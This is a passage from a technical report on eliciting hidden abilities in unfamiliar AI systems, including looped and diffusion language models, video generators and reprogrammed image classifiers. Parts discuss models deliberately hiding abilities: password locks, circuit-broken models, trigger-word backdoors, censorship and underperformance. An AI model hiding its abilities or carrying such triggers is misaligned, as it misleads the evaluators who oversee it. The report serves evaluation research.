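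Third, it needs a training procedure that works on the architecture. In these studies, people designed the training, drawing on years of experience with transformers to choose settings such as the number of training steps. The developer of a new system would at least know how to train it, so an evaluator working with the developer could start from that procedure. A coding agent could then try different settings and keep those that raised the score.

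Adding random noise to the weights requires no demonstration or training procedure. The noise might disrupt whatever hides an ability before it damages the ability itself. This method would suit an unfamiliar system well if it worked reliably, but so far it hasn't. Taylor and colleagues found that it multiplied scores by an average of 1.09 where models were hiding an ability and 1.04 where they weren't. On Niyigaba and colleagues' circuit-broken models, accuracy after adding noise was close to zero.

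### Whether planted abilities resemble natural ones

A password lock may be unusually easy to break. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it can work by a simple rule, while a natural ability might depend on the situation in more complicated ways. They had also trained their models to do the hidden task well, which probably made the ability easier to elicit. Because the locked models were imitating attempts at the task, reinforcement learning usually had something to reinforce.

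*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies a more natural case. Chinese developers train their models to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers about these subjects but sometimes give true ones, so they have the knowledge. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to generate 960 questions on 12 such subjects, then chose 90 test questions from those that a Qwen3 model answered least accurately. To score the answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from the responses of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini.

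Three methods increased truthful answers most reliably: having the model continue plain text without the chat format, showing it examples of truthful answers, and fine-tuning it on honest answers about unrelated subjects. The best tool in AuditBench was also based on plain-text continuation, which is some evidence that results on planted behaviours carry over. The strongest methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method eliminated false answers. Fine-tuning on unrelated subjects helped here, although training on other tasks had not unlocked Oak's hacking ability.

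Censorship is only a partly natural example of hidden abilities, since developers add it on purpose and it hides knowledge that people already have. The researchers also chose questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, which favours methods that make an occasional success more common. An unfamiliar system's abilities might be unknown simply because nobody had given it the right input. In that case, there would be no habit of hiding them for training to remove, and evaluators would have no version that showed them openly to compare it with.

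## Recurrent-depth and diffusion language models: settings that no prompt reaches

A setting outside the input can also hide an ability. Recurrent-depth language models run some of their layers repeatedly, and whoever runs the model chooses how many times. Diffusion language models can fill in the words of an answer in any order, which is set by a separate rule. Both kinds take prompts and produce answers in ordinary text, so they show how much difficulty new internals cause when the language interface stays the same.

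### Running the same layers many times

An ordinary language model passes each token once through a fixed stack of layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe a model with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers, which can run its middle four as often as the user likes. Two opening layers P turn the text x into numbers e. The middle block R then updates an internal state s, which starts out random, r times. Two closing layers C turn the final state into probabilities p for the next token:

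$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e,\, s_{i-1}) \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The text passes through eight layers when r = 1 and 132 (2 + 4 × 32 + 2) when r = 32, using the same weights. The repetition gives the model more computation before each word, as written reasoning does for an ordinary model.

During training, r varied at random around an average of 32, so the model learned to work with different numbers of repetitions. A prompt can't change r, because r is set in the program that runs the model.

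The table gives the model's percentage accuracy at two values of r. On GSM8K, the prompt included eight worked examples. The strict score requires the answer in a set format, while the flexible score accepts the right number in other formats too.

| Test | Guessing | r = 1 | r = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, strict score | 0 | 0.0 | 34.8 |
| GSM8K, flexible score | 0 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| SciQ (science facts) | 25 | 47.1 | 93.5 |
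| ARC (harder science questions) | 25 | 24.1 | 38.2 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 50 | 49.4 | 59.4 |

An evaluator who tested only at r = 1 would have reported that the model could not do grade-school mathematics and did no better than guessing on ARC and WinoGrande.

### Searching over r and searching over prompts

Suppose an evaluator receives this model with r set to 1 and has two optimizers to try on it.

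The first optimizer tries r = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, with ten GSM8K questions at each value. At r = 32 the model solves 34.8% of questions by the strict score, so the chance that it fails all ten is 0.652^10, or about 1.4%. Seventy answers are therefore almost certainly enough to show that r matters. The search takes about four times as much computation as the ten questions at r = 32 alone.

The second optimizer leaves r at 1 and rewrites the prompt. Its starting prompt solves none of the 1,319 test questions. If the true success rate were even 0.3%, there would be a 98% chance of at least one success, so the rate is almost certainly lower. Unless some new prompt does far better, every candidate scores zero. Both terms in Gao and colleagues' formula are then also zero, and the optimizer has no score differences to use in choosing between prompts.

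Nobody appears to have run that second search, but it would probably fail, for two reasons. First, the examples in the starting prompt already showed the reasoning in steps, which is the best-known idea in prompting. Second, Geiping and colleagues found that at r = 1 the model practically stopped improving after the first 180 billion tokens of training. Between then and the end of training at 800 billion tokens, its flexible GSM8K score at r = 32 rose from 10.2% to 42.1%, so what it learned in that period helped only with repeated passes.

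Prompts matter again once r is high enough. At r = 32, adding a system prompt (general instructions placed before the conversation) raised the flexible score from 34.6% to 42.1%. The best r also depends on the prompt. On ARC, the model stopped improving after 8 to 12 repetitions when the prompt contained no solved examples, but with 25 to 50 examples it kept improving up to about 32. An evaluator who chose r = 8 using a short prompt, then kept r fixed while searching for better prompts, would undervalue prompts with many examples.

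### When more repetitions make a model worse

Evaluators can't simply turn r up as far as it will go. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, tested Ouro-1.4B, a newer model that also runs its layers in a loop. Its accuracy on three mathematics tests peaked and then fell:

| Repetitions | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) | AMC23 (%) |
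|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9 | 54.8 | 35.0 |
| 4 | 75.2 | 59.6 | 50.0 |
| 8 | 58.2 | 40.8 | 40.0 |

Two repetitions were best for the grade-school problems and four for the harder tests. The researchers also tested two ordinary models that another team had converted to run in loops. Going from two repetitions to eight changed their GSM8K accuracy by no more than two points. The effect of r can thus vary greatly between looped models, so experience with one is a poor guide to another. A short search over r takes little enough compute to repeat for every model and every test.

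To find the cause of the decline, the team trained tiny looped models to add four-digit numbers. In some designs, the internal state grew with every repetition until the answers were useless. In others, it settled, but often on values that gave wrong answers. A training method that penalises this instability reduced the decline in Ouro, whose GSM8K accuracy then fell from 82.0% at four repetitions to 74.5% at eight.

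Sometimes a number that looks like a setting can't be changed after training. *LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares models that were each trained from scratch on 18 trillion tokens with a different number of loops, and tested only with that number. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the one-loop model scored 43.0%, the two-loop model 64.4% and the three-loop model 27.6%. Nobody knows what the three-loop model would score with two loops, so an evaluator who had only that model might have no way to reach 64.4%.

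### Filling in words in any order

A masked diffusion model starts its answer as a row of blanks. At each step it predicts a word for every blank at once, and a rule determines which predictions to keep. The model then uses the kept words to predict the rest. The usual rule is to keep the predictions the model is most confident about, wherever they are in the answer.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Thoughts*, show why the order matters. If the rule fills positions $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_n$ in that order, the model's probability of producing the text x is

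$$p(x \mid \text{order}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p\big(x_{i_t} \mid x_{i_1}, \dots, x_{i_{t-1}}\big)$$

For a perfect model, this product would be the same in every order. Real models predict well from some half-finished answers and badly from others, so a different order can turn a wrong answer into a right one. An answer with n positions has n! possible orders, or about 3.6 million for ten positions. An optimizer could try each of a handful of values of r, but there are too many orders for that, so it has to look for a good rule for choosing the order.

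### The order of reasoning and answer

With ordinary models, evaluators know to ask for the reasoning before the answer, because a model that writes the answer first can't use reasoning it hasn't written yet. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, compared the two orders on arithmetic problems whose numbers were scattered through a long passage. Asking for the answer first lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model, from 91.8% to 29.4%, but lowered that of LLaDA, a diffusion model, only from 69.0% to 57.3%.

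LLaDA can put the answer first in its output but work it out later. On problems of the form (X + Y) × Z, it fixed the answer after about 63 of 256 steps on average, compared with 12 when the researchers made it work from left to right. The decoding rule delayed the answer because the model was less confident about it than about the reasoning. When the answer was about as easy to predict as the steps leading to it, the model often fixed it too early. The delay also gave less protection to Dream, a diffusion model built from an ordinary model's weights, which lost 46% of its GSM8K accuracy when it had to answer first. The protection therefore depends on how a model was trained as well as how it generates text.

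Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, found that a diffusion model sometimes fixes the answer before most of the reasoning, even though the answer comes last on the page. They compared letting the model fill blanks in any order, as usual, with restricting it to the 16 positions starting at the leftmost blank. The table gives the accuracy of each method on 1,069 GSM8K questions.

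| Prompt | Free order (%) | Near left to right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Allows reasoning | 76.9 | 82.5 |
| Adds "Let's think step by step" | 74.3 | 83.2 |

With free order, the most famous phrase in prompting lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and raised the share of responses in which the model filled in the answer first from 15.9% to 24.5%. With the stricter rule, the phrase made no clear difference. A prompt optimizer limited to free order would discard the phrase without revealing that the rule caused the drop. Switching to the stricter rule raised accuracy by 5.6 points without the phrase and 8.9 with it. Both gains were larger than the phrase's effect under either rule.

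Responses that fix the answer early might come from harder questions, so Yeom and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They turned GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions, reserved one position for the answer and kept it blank until about halfway through generation. LLaDA's accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.0%, and Dream's from 55.3% to 69.7%. Delaying a word of the reasoning by the same amount added less than a percentage point in either model, so the improvement came from delaying the answer specifically.

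The number of blanks, which has to be chosen in advance, also matters. On competition mathematics, the near-left-to-right rule improved LLaDA's accuracy by 9.3 points with 256 blanks but by only 0.4 with 1,024. An evaluator who tested the rule only with 1,024 blanks would have concluded that it barely helps.

Diffusion models also accept prompt text inside the answer. In *Thinking Inside the Mask*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed headings for each reasoning step among the blanks of the answer, and the model filled in the text around them. Combined with a rule for when to finalize the answer, this improved LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K by up to 17.29%. GEPA and the other prompt optimizers could easily write such headings, but they put all their text before the answer, so someone would first have to add positions within the answer to their search space.

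### Learning a better order

Xu's team left the diffusion model's weights unchanged and trained a small extra network to choose which position to fill next. They trained it on problems with known solutions and rewarded each choice with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct entry at that position. The network therefore learned to leave a position until the entries around it made the correct one easy to predict. The table shows the results on Sudoku for a model with a billion parameters.

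| Order | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 62.7 |
| An order based on how experts solve Sudoku | 76.6 |
| Most confident prediction first | 82.0 |
| Learned order | 91.8 |

The experts' order did worse than the simple confidence rule, although it is a sensible way to solve a Sudoku. When the researchers then trained the model to follow the experts' order, it solved 97.8% of the puzzles, about as many as with the same training on the learned order. The experts' order had not suited what the model could do before this training. This is good evidence for search, because experiments on the model were a better guide than human knowledge of the task.

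The same method raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter LLaDA model from 64% to 76% on GSM8K, and from 39.5% to 41% on a programming test. But a coding agent could find about as large an improvement on GSM8K by changing one number, the block size. The model must finish one block of positions before starting the next. Xu and colleagues' figures imply that the best simple rule scored roughly 65% when it could choose among all 256 positions, and just under 80% with blocks of 32.

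Learning an order requires more access than changing the block size. The extra network takes the model's internal signals as input, and computing its reward requires correct written solutions. Rewarding only the right final answer also worked, though often slightly less well, so a program that checks answers could replace the written solutions. Neither version would work through an online service that returns only finished text.

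### An old harness and a new kind of training

A change in training alone can make existing tools work poorly with a new model. In 2024, METR tested GPT-4o and other models with one simple harness, a loop that let the model run commands, use Python and submit an answer. METR made only minor changes to it for each model. OpenAI then released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, according to the *o1 system card*. When METR tested o1-preview, a small amount of work on the harness substantially improved the model's performance. Many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when METR's access ended, so its staff could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do.

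OpenAI also had a harness written specifically for o1-preview and its smaller version, to pick Python commands out of their answers. This is only modest evidence that reasoning models needed new tools, since work on a harness often helps ordinary models too. But even though o1-preview still took and produced text, professional testers ran out of time to adapt to it. A larger change in design would probably take them longer.

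### Methods that carried over to recurrent networks

Some techniques have still worked on a different architecture. Transformers look back at every earlier word, whereas the language models Mamba and RWKV carry forward a running summary of fixed size, called the state. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three methods designed for transformers on these models.

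The first method, steering, worked on both architectures, although for some behaviours the effect was smaller than in transformers of similar size. The second, the tuned lens, shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. It worked much as it does in transformers.

The third resembles the tests on planted abilities. The researchers trained Mamba to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained simple classifiers on its internal signals, using easy questions without "Bob". On hard questions with "Bob", these classifiers still picked out the right answers much better than chance, so the knowledge was recoverable.

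Paulo and colleagues also found that they could steer RWKV through its state. They computed the difference between the model's states after "Use French" and after "Write in English", then added it to the state once, just before the reply. Asked in English for a story about dogs, the model told one in French. Transformers have no such state, so a search that only copied old methods would not have included this one, and people thought of it because they knew how the new models worked.

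The tuned lens carried over because each layer in Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, adds a correction to a running total. A method has to change when a design lacks the part it relies on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, reports that researchers have since adapted several methods to Mamba and RWKV "with varying success". Many methods examine the prediction of the next word, so they don't apply directly to diffusion language models, which predict many words at once. An evaluator facing a new architecture could therefore start by listing the parts it shares with older ones, though a truly unfamiliar system would share few.

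### Who has to expose a setting

If a company offers a recurrent-depth model as an online service and fixes r, an outside evaluator can test the model only at that value, however good the search is. The company could raise r later without retraining anything, and so could anyone who stole the weights. An evaluation at the default value would then understate what the model can do. To prevent this, the company would have to let evaluators change settings that its customers can't.

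A coding agent with the source code and weights might find such settings on its own. Geiping's team published both, and the code contains a loop with an adjustable number of passes, r. Changing that number is an obvious experiment, so today's agents could probably find r. They could probably also replace the rule that chooses positions in a diffusion model, since the near-left-to-right rule takes only a few lines of code. But the evaluator would have to allow such edits, and searches like Meta-Harness normally change only the harness, not the program that runs the model's layers.

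Nobody appears to have tested this on a setting that the agent couldn't have read about. Papers describe looped models and the orders in which diffusion models reveal tokens, and the agents' training data probably include some of those papers, so the search would still depend on language. A fair test would use a new kind of setting and remove from the code the comments and any names that hint at what the setting does.

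Without such ideas, an agent could list every number in the code and vary each one. With 20 settings and five values for each, changing one at a time takes 81 runs, including the default. This would find r in Geiping's model, but it could miss settings that help only in combination, as when a prompt full of examples needs a higher r. Also trying every pair of settings brings the total to 3,121 runs, which is feasible if each run takes little compute. Trying every combination would take 5^20 runs, or about 95 trillion.

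Code also doesn't always show which values were used in training. The loop counts in Geiping's model and LoopCoder-v2 could look similar to an agent, but only Geiping's model was trained with a varying number of loops. If a model fails at a value outside its training range, a search won't show whether a different training run would have made that value useful. The developer knows the range and could give evaluators a list of every setting, with its default and the values used in training.

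## Video models: who thinks of the tasks to test

Veo 3, a video generator Google released in July 2025, takes a starting picture and a written instruction and produces an eight-second video. Google trained it to generate videos, but Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, asked whether it could also find the edges of objects or solve a maze. An optimizer could have improved their instructions, but it is less clear that it could have thought of trying a maze or judged from the video whether Veo 3 had solved it.

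### How Veo 3 showed its abilities

To test a video generator on a task, an evaluator has to invent an event that would show the answer. For edge detection, Wiedemer and colleagues asked for the edges to turn into black outlines while everything else faded away. For segmentation, or separating a picture into its objects, they asked for a flat colour to cover each object in turn. For maze solving, they asked for a red circle to slide along the white path to a green one.

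They made 18,384 videos, some with the older Veo 2 for comparison. They first explored 62 tasks, making twelve videos for each and judging by eye which had succeeded. They then measured seven tasks on larger sets of pictures, mostly using programs to score the results.

Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photograph in all twelve videos, but it popped numbered bubbles in the right order in only one. Its edge detection scored 0.77 with ten attempts per picture, compared with 0.90 for a specialised model. In segmentation it matched Nano Banana, Google's image editor. It solved 78% of the smallest mazes at least once in ten attempts, while Veo 2 solved 14%. On two kinds of visual analogy it did worse than random guessing because it made consistent mistakes, such as reflecting objects along the wrong axis.

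### The effect of wording and staging

Veo 3's segmentation score was 0.74 when the instruction asked for a green background and 0.66 when it asked for a white one. The researchers suspect that the training videos included many green screens.

Wording mattered much more in a symmetry task, where Veo 3 had to mirror a coloured pattern from the left half of a grid onto the right. The researchers tried ten instructions on 25 familiar shapes and 25 random patterns. The table shows the percentage of grids that Veo 3 completed without a mistake with five of these instructions.

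| Instruction, in outline | Shapes | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect the pattern instantly and leave the original as it is | 48 | 68 |
| Reflect the pattern | 28 | 40 |
| "You're a master symmetry solver", followed by the task | 24 | 8 |
| Complete the pattern by filling in the right-hand side | 12 | 4 |
| Show a pixel artist drawing a symmetrical pattern | 8 | 20 |

The gap between the best and worst instruction was 40 percentage points for shapes and 64 for random patterns. The 4% result is partly because the instruction never mentions symmetry. But the model reached only 8% with the "master symmetry solver" instruction, which does mention it. Telling a model that it is an expert is a common trick with language models, but it helped little here.

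Other techniques came from watching the videos. Veo 3 tends to keep things moving after it has finished a task, which can spoil the answer. The researchers therefore sometimes asked for a spinning colour wheel in a corner, which gave the model something harmless to animate. They also suggest asking for a glowing red dot when the task is complete, so the evaluator knows which frame to score.

### An optimizer for words and pictures

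*Visual prompt engineering for video models* (Geirhos, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for better prompts for a newer version, Veo 3.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model that can also read images, proposes either a new instruction or a new look for the starting picture. For a new look, an image editor makes five versions and Gemini keeps the one most faithful to the original.

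In one task, Veo 3.1 had to pick out three numbers in order, from smallest to largest. It succeeded in 4% of videos with the original prompt, 86% with the best of 20 new instructions and 76% with the best of 20 new looks. The researchers chose the best instruction and look using the same five pictures on which they reported results, so luck may have added a few points, but it can't explain gains this large. On another task, connecting dots of the same colour, none of the proposed changes helped much.

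The most general finding was that video models do better with realistic scenes than with sketches. In a test of predicting where a rolling ball will land, the researchers replaced the drawn circle and lines with a billiard ball and wooden shelves, and Veo 3.1's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 59.3%. They wrote that edit themselves, and the 2025 study had already recommended realistic scenes. But on ten of the ball problems, one of the automatic search's 20 looks raised accuracy from 57% to 73%.

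The search could change how a task looked and which event displayed the answer. But all six tasks in the study came from earlier tests that people had put together.

### Which model solved the problem

Google's online service passes each instruction through a language model that rewrites it for the video model. If the task is a Sudoku, the language model could solve it and put the solution in the new prompt, so that the video model only has to draw the digits. Wiedemer and colleagues think this is likely for some tasks. A similar problem arose in the household game, where a coding agent's program replaced the model under test.

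To check whether the rewriter was solving the tasks, the researchers gave the pictures from three of them (mazes, symmetry and steering a robot) to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong language model at the time. Gemini couldn't solve them reliably, so the rewriter probably didn't supply those answers. Most of the 62 exploratory tasks weren't checked this way. The result also depended on the format, because Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small mazes given as text characters.

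Geirhos and colleagues took more direct precautions. In the ball task, they removed the three buckets from the edited pictures so that a rewriter couldn't name the bucket where the ball should land. They also tested an open video model, Wan2.2, with its rewriter on and off. It scored 37.7% with the rewriter and 42.3% without it, so its success did not come from the rewriter.

The picture optimizer can create the same problem. In one task, Veo 3.1 has to find two blue balls among red balls and blue squares. The edits that worked best included enlarging the blue balls and fading everything else. An editor that does this has already found the blue balls, so part of the higher score comes from the editor's ability rather than Veo's.

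### More cautious results

Guo, Chen and colleagues tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (October 2025). Five experts chose cases from existing benchmarks and wrote the instructions, and Veo 3 made six videos for each case. It could follow a short, simple path but lost track of long ones and often broke the rules of geometry. The researchers concluded that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own.

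The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Wiedemer and colleagues treated any success as a sign of ability, while Guo and colleagues wanted dependable performance.

Later models are still unreliable. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video models on 27 tasks, such as untying a knot. The best, Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0 out of 100, and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. The researchers included a task only if at least one current model could solve an easy example and at least one failed. This rule makes the comparison informative, but it excludes any ability that no existing model has shown.

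In November 2026, *ViDecide* reported that two models tuned on reasoning examples solved only 11.3% and 7.7% of a set of multi-step tasks. Training models to generate frames in order and to stop when they had finished worked better on every benchmark, reaching 77.9% on one type of puzzle. This required changing how the models were trained, which a search over prompts cannot do.

Ideas borrowed from language models can also mislead researchers about how a video model works. Wiedemer and colleagues compared successive frames to the steps of written reasoning. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) found that the reasoning happens mainly across diffusion steps, which gradually turn noise into a video. An evaluator who wants a video model to reason for longer might therefore start by increasing the number of diffusion steps, which a prompt can't set.

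### Recognising a success

Videos are hard to score automatically. *MMGR* (2025) used a model that can read images to judge Veo 3's maze videos, and reported moderate success. But people who watched the videos saw the moving object pass through walls too quickly for the judge to detect. A search guided by that judge could favour prompts that produce fast, illegal moves.

Smooth motion is also a poor guide to whether a video model can do a task. In *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), Kling 1.6 scored 77.0% for the visual quality of its process but reached the right result only 1.6% of the time.

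A judge may also lack the understanding it is supposed to test. Geirhos and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict where the ball would land, and it was right 96% of the time. When they turned the buckets upside down, its accuracy fell to 4% because it kept predicting that the ball would land inside a bucket. When asked, it correctly said that the buckets were upside down.

Scoring can also be too harsh. Veo 3 lost marks in edge detection for outlining leaves and tyre treads that the people who made the reference images had left out. The researchers noticed this by looking at the pictures. In another test, Veo 3 was told to zoom in on an object but singled it out with a person's hand. Guo and colleagues, who ran that test, accepted this as a good answer, but a strict program might have rejected it.

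Automatic judges can still be useful. For three of the tasks, Gemini wrote a marking guide for each new prompt and scored the videos. It agreed with a person on about 86% of 216 videos, and it never passed one that the person failed. On mazes, agreement rose from 76% to 85% when the researchers laid a grid over the video. But someone had to compare Gemini's scores with a person's to discover that it needed the grid.

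### Letting an AI propose the tasks

AI can suggest tasks as well as prompts. Wiedemer and colleagues used Gemini to brainstorm ideas for their study. Automated Capability Discovery leaves this work entirely to a scientist model, which repeats four steps.

1. Review. The scientist sees a random sample of the tasks in an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. Propose. It writes a new type of task as a Python program, with two examples, instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers. It also checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty.
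3. Filter. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is new in an interesting way.
4. Test. The subject attempts the task several times. The archive records consistent successes as capabilities and consistent failures as weaknesses.

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, GPT-4o served as both scientist and subject for 5,000 rounds. This produced 1,330 new tasks, from legal questions to spatial puzzles, at about ten cents each. About a fifth of its proposals were still new at the end. With the same subject but Claude Sonnet 3.5 as scientist, the search produced 2,873 tasks, including one to design a language for an aquatic species that navigates by echoes. The choice of scientist therefore affects which tasks the search finds.

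The researchers hired people to check the GPT-4o tasks, and they considered 92.2% of them clear and valid. The scoring is less convincing. The researchers measured its agreement with people by

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the share of answers that both the automatic scoring and the people marked correct (72.2%). FP is the share that only the automatic scoring marked correct (17.0%), and FN is the share that only the people marked correct (6.4%). The result is 0.86, slightly below the 0.88 that marking every answer correct would have given. People marked about 21.5% of the answers wrong, and the automatic scoring marked only about a fifth of those wrong. Some of the disagreements may be the people's mistakes, especially on difficult tasks.

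All the subjects were language models, mainly GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, and the scoring function accepts only text. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) reuses the scientist's instructions, also for language models.

The closest step towards other targets is *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a questioner to find the weaknesses of models that take images as input. The questioner found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and covered 11 skills that no other method had tested. The models being tested still take questions and give answers in words.

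### What a version for video would need

Nobody appears to have built a version of Automated Capability Discovery for video generators, but most of the parts exist. Gemini can write instructions and marking guides, and an image editor can make the starting pictures. At $3.20 per Veo 3.1 video, testing 1,330 tasks with twelve videos each would cost about $51,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

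A language model could probably have proposed many of the 62 tasks that Wiedemer and colleagues tested. They drew on computer vision, optical illusions, inkblot tests and puzzles from Reddit, and language models are trained on text about all of these. AI could therefore take over much of the work of thinking of tasks here, although people would still need to check the scoring.

Deciding which tasks to try next might need a different approach. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) convert written descriptions of abilities into points on a map, with similar descriptions close together. A statistical model predicts the target's score at each point, and one version of the search tests the ability whose score is most uncertain. This works only if abilities with similar descriptions have similar scores. Veo 3's scores can differ widely even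 when the wording is identical. Wiedemer and colleagues used one instruction for four pattern-completion puzzles, and Veo 3 succeeded in all twelve videos with arrows but only four of twelve with dots.

To test an unfamiliar system, an AI scientist could start with tasks people have set for other machines, though it might miss abilities nobody has described. It would also have to write a scoring function for each task. With Veo 3, people could catch scoring mistakes by watching the video, but they might be unable to catch them with a system whose outputs they can't understand.

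## Image, protein and genome models: searching without words

Video generators still take written instructions, so a language model can search for better ones. Many other systems take only pictures, molecules or DNA sequences. An optimizer for such a system usually has to treat the input as a set of numbers, adjust them and see how the score changes. Researchers did this before most prompt optimizers existed, and it often works. In some experiments it worked even on networks that had learned nothing, so success doesn't always show that the target had the ability.

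### A frame of pixels that changes the task

An image classifier chooses a label for a picture. Most of the classifiers in this section learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) showed that a coloured frame around a small picture could make such a classifier do a different task. They called the method adversarial because they had attackers in mind, such as someone using a company's photo service for their own computing.

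One of the new tasks was to count white squares. The researchers put a small picture of one to ten squares, 36 pixels wide, in the middle of an image 299 pixels wide, and filled the rest with a pattern P:

$$P = \tanh(W \odot M), \qquad X_{\text{adv}} = \tilde{X} + P$$

W holds the numbers the search can adjust, one for each colour value of each pixel. M is 0 where the small picture goes and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so the pattern leaves the middle clear. The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, the range the classifier accepts. X̃ is the small picture on a blank background, and the same pattern surrounds every small picture.

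The classifier can only answer with ImageNet labels, so the researchers gave ten of these labels new meanings. "White shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. The search then looked for the frame that made the right labels most likely:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W}\; \Big( -\log p\big(h(y) \mid X_{\text{adv}}\big) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 \Big)$$

Here y is the right answer, h(y) is the ImageNet label that stands for it, and the last term discourages extreme values. Elsayed and colleagues had access to the weights, so they could calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change in each of the frame's roughly 264,000 numbers would affect the result. They could then adjust all the numbers at once.

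The table gives the percentage accuracy of six classifiers on new pictures. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories. Guessing would score about 10% on every task.

| Classifier | Counting squares | Handwritten digits | Digits with shuffled pixels | CIFAR-10 | Digits, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 69.1 | 45.4 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 66.8 | 18.6 |
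| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 96.8 | 67.2 | 11.4 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 62.1 | 10.3 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 63.0 | 17.6 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7 | 95.0 | 97.2 | 58.6 | 93.3 |

Nobody had trained these classifiers to count, and their ordinary answers gave no reason to think they could. The frame is the same for every picture, so it can't do the counting itself and can only change how the classifier processes the picture in the middle.

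A very simple classifier could not be reprogrammed this way. If its output is a weighted sum, it can be split into a part for the picture x and a part for the frame θ:

$$v_x^{\top} x + v_\theta^{\top} \theta$$

The frame then adds the same amount to the output whatever the picture shows. It can make one answer more common, but it can't change how the picture affects the output. Deep networks don't have this limit because their layers combine the frame and the picture in more complicated ways.

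The fourth column of the table shows the results of a test of whether the method relies on digits resembling photographs. Elsayed and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every digit in the same random way, which destroyed its shape, and the accuracy hardly changed.

This search doesn't depend on words in any of the three ways defined at the start of the report. The classifier takes pixels, its labels could just as well be numbers, and the optimizer follows a gradient instead of ideas from text. But people still chose each task and supplied thousands of pictures with the right answers. The CIFAR-10 scores are only lower bounds, because Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether the search had missed better frames.

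*Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025) groups learned frames with written prompts because both redirect a fixed network to a new task by changing its input. RLPrompt's gibberish prompts fit this description well.

### Searching without access to the weights

An outside evaluator often can't calculate a gradient, but can estimate one from changes in the score. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, used this method to reprogram classifiers with black-box access. Let f(W) be the error with frame W, which has d adjustable numbers. The search nudges the whole frame by a small amount β in a random direction U, measures the change in the error, and repeats this for q directions:

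$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} d\,\cdot\,\frac{f(W + \beta U_j) - f(W)}{\beta}\; U_j$$

The more a direction changes the error, the more weight it gets in the average. The search then moves the frame against the estimated gradient to reduce the error, and repeats the process. Each picture takes q + 1 queries per step.

The cost grows with the number of inputs because a random direction among many thousands is almost at right angles to the useful one, so each query gives little information. For small nudges, the formula implies an expected squared error, relative to the true gradient ∇f, of

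$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar{g} - \nabla f \rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2} \approx \frac{d-1}{q}$$

An optimizer that varies twice as many numbers needs twice as many queries to estimate the gradient equally well. With 150,000 numbers and 25 directions, the ratio is about 6,000, so the error is typically 77 times as long as the gradient. The search can still make progress because the random errors of successive steps partly cancel out, while the useful parts add up.

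Tsai and colleagues tried the method on three medical tasks, using a ResNet 50 trained on ImageNet. The table compares its accuracy with that of fine-tuning and of the original method, which uses the model's weights.

| Task | Frame found with the weights (%) | Frame found by black-box search (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism, from brain scans | 73.0 | 70.3 | 52.9 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 80.5 | 79.3 | 76.6 |
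| Type of skin lesion | 82.1 | 81.7 | 76.9 |

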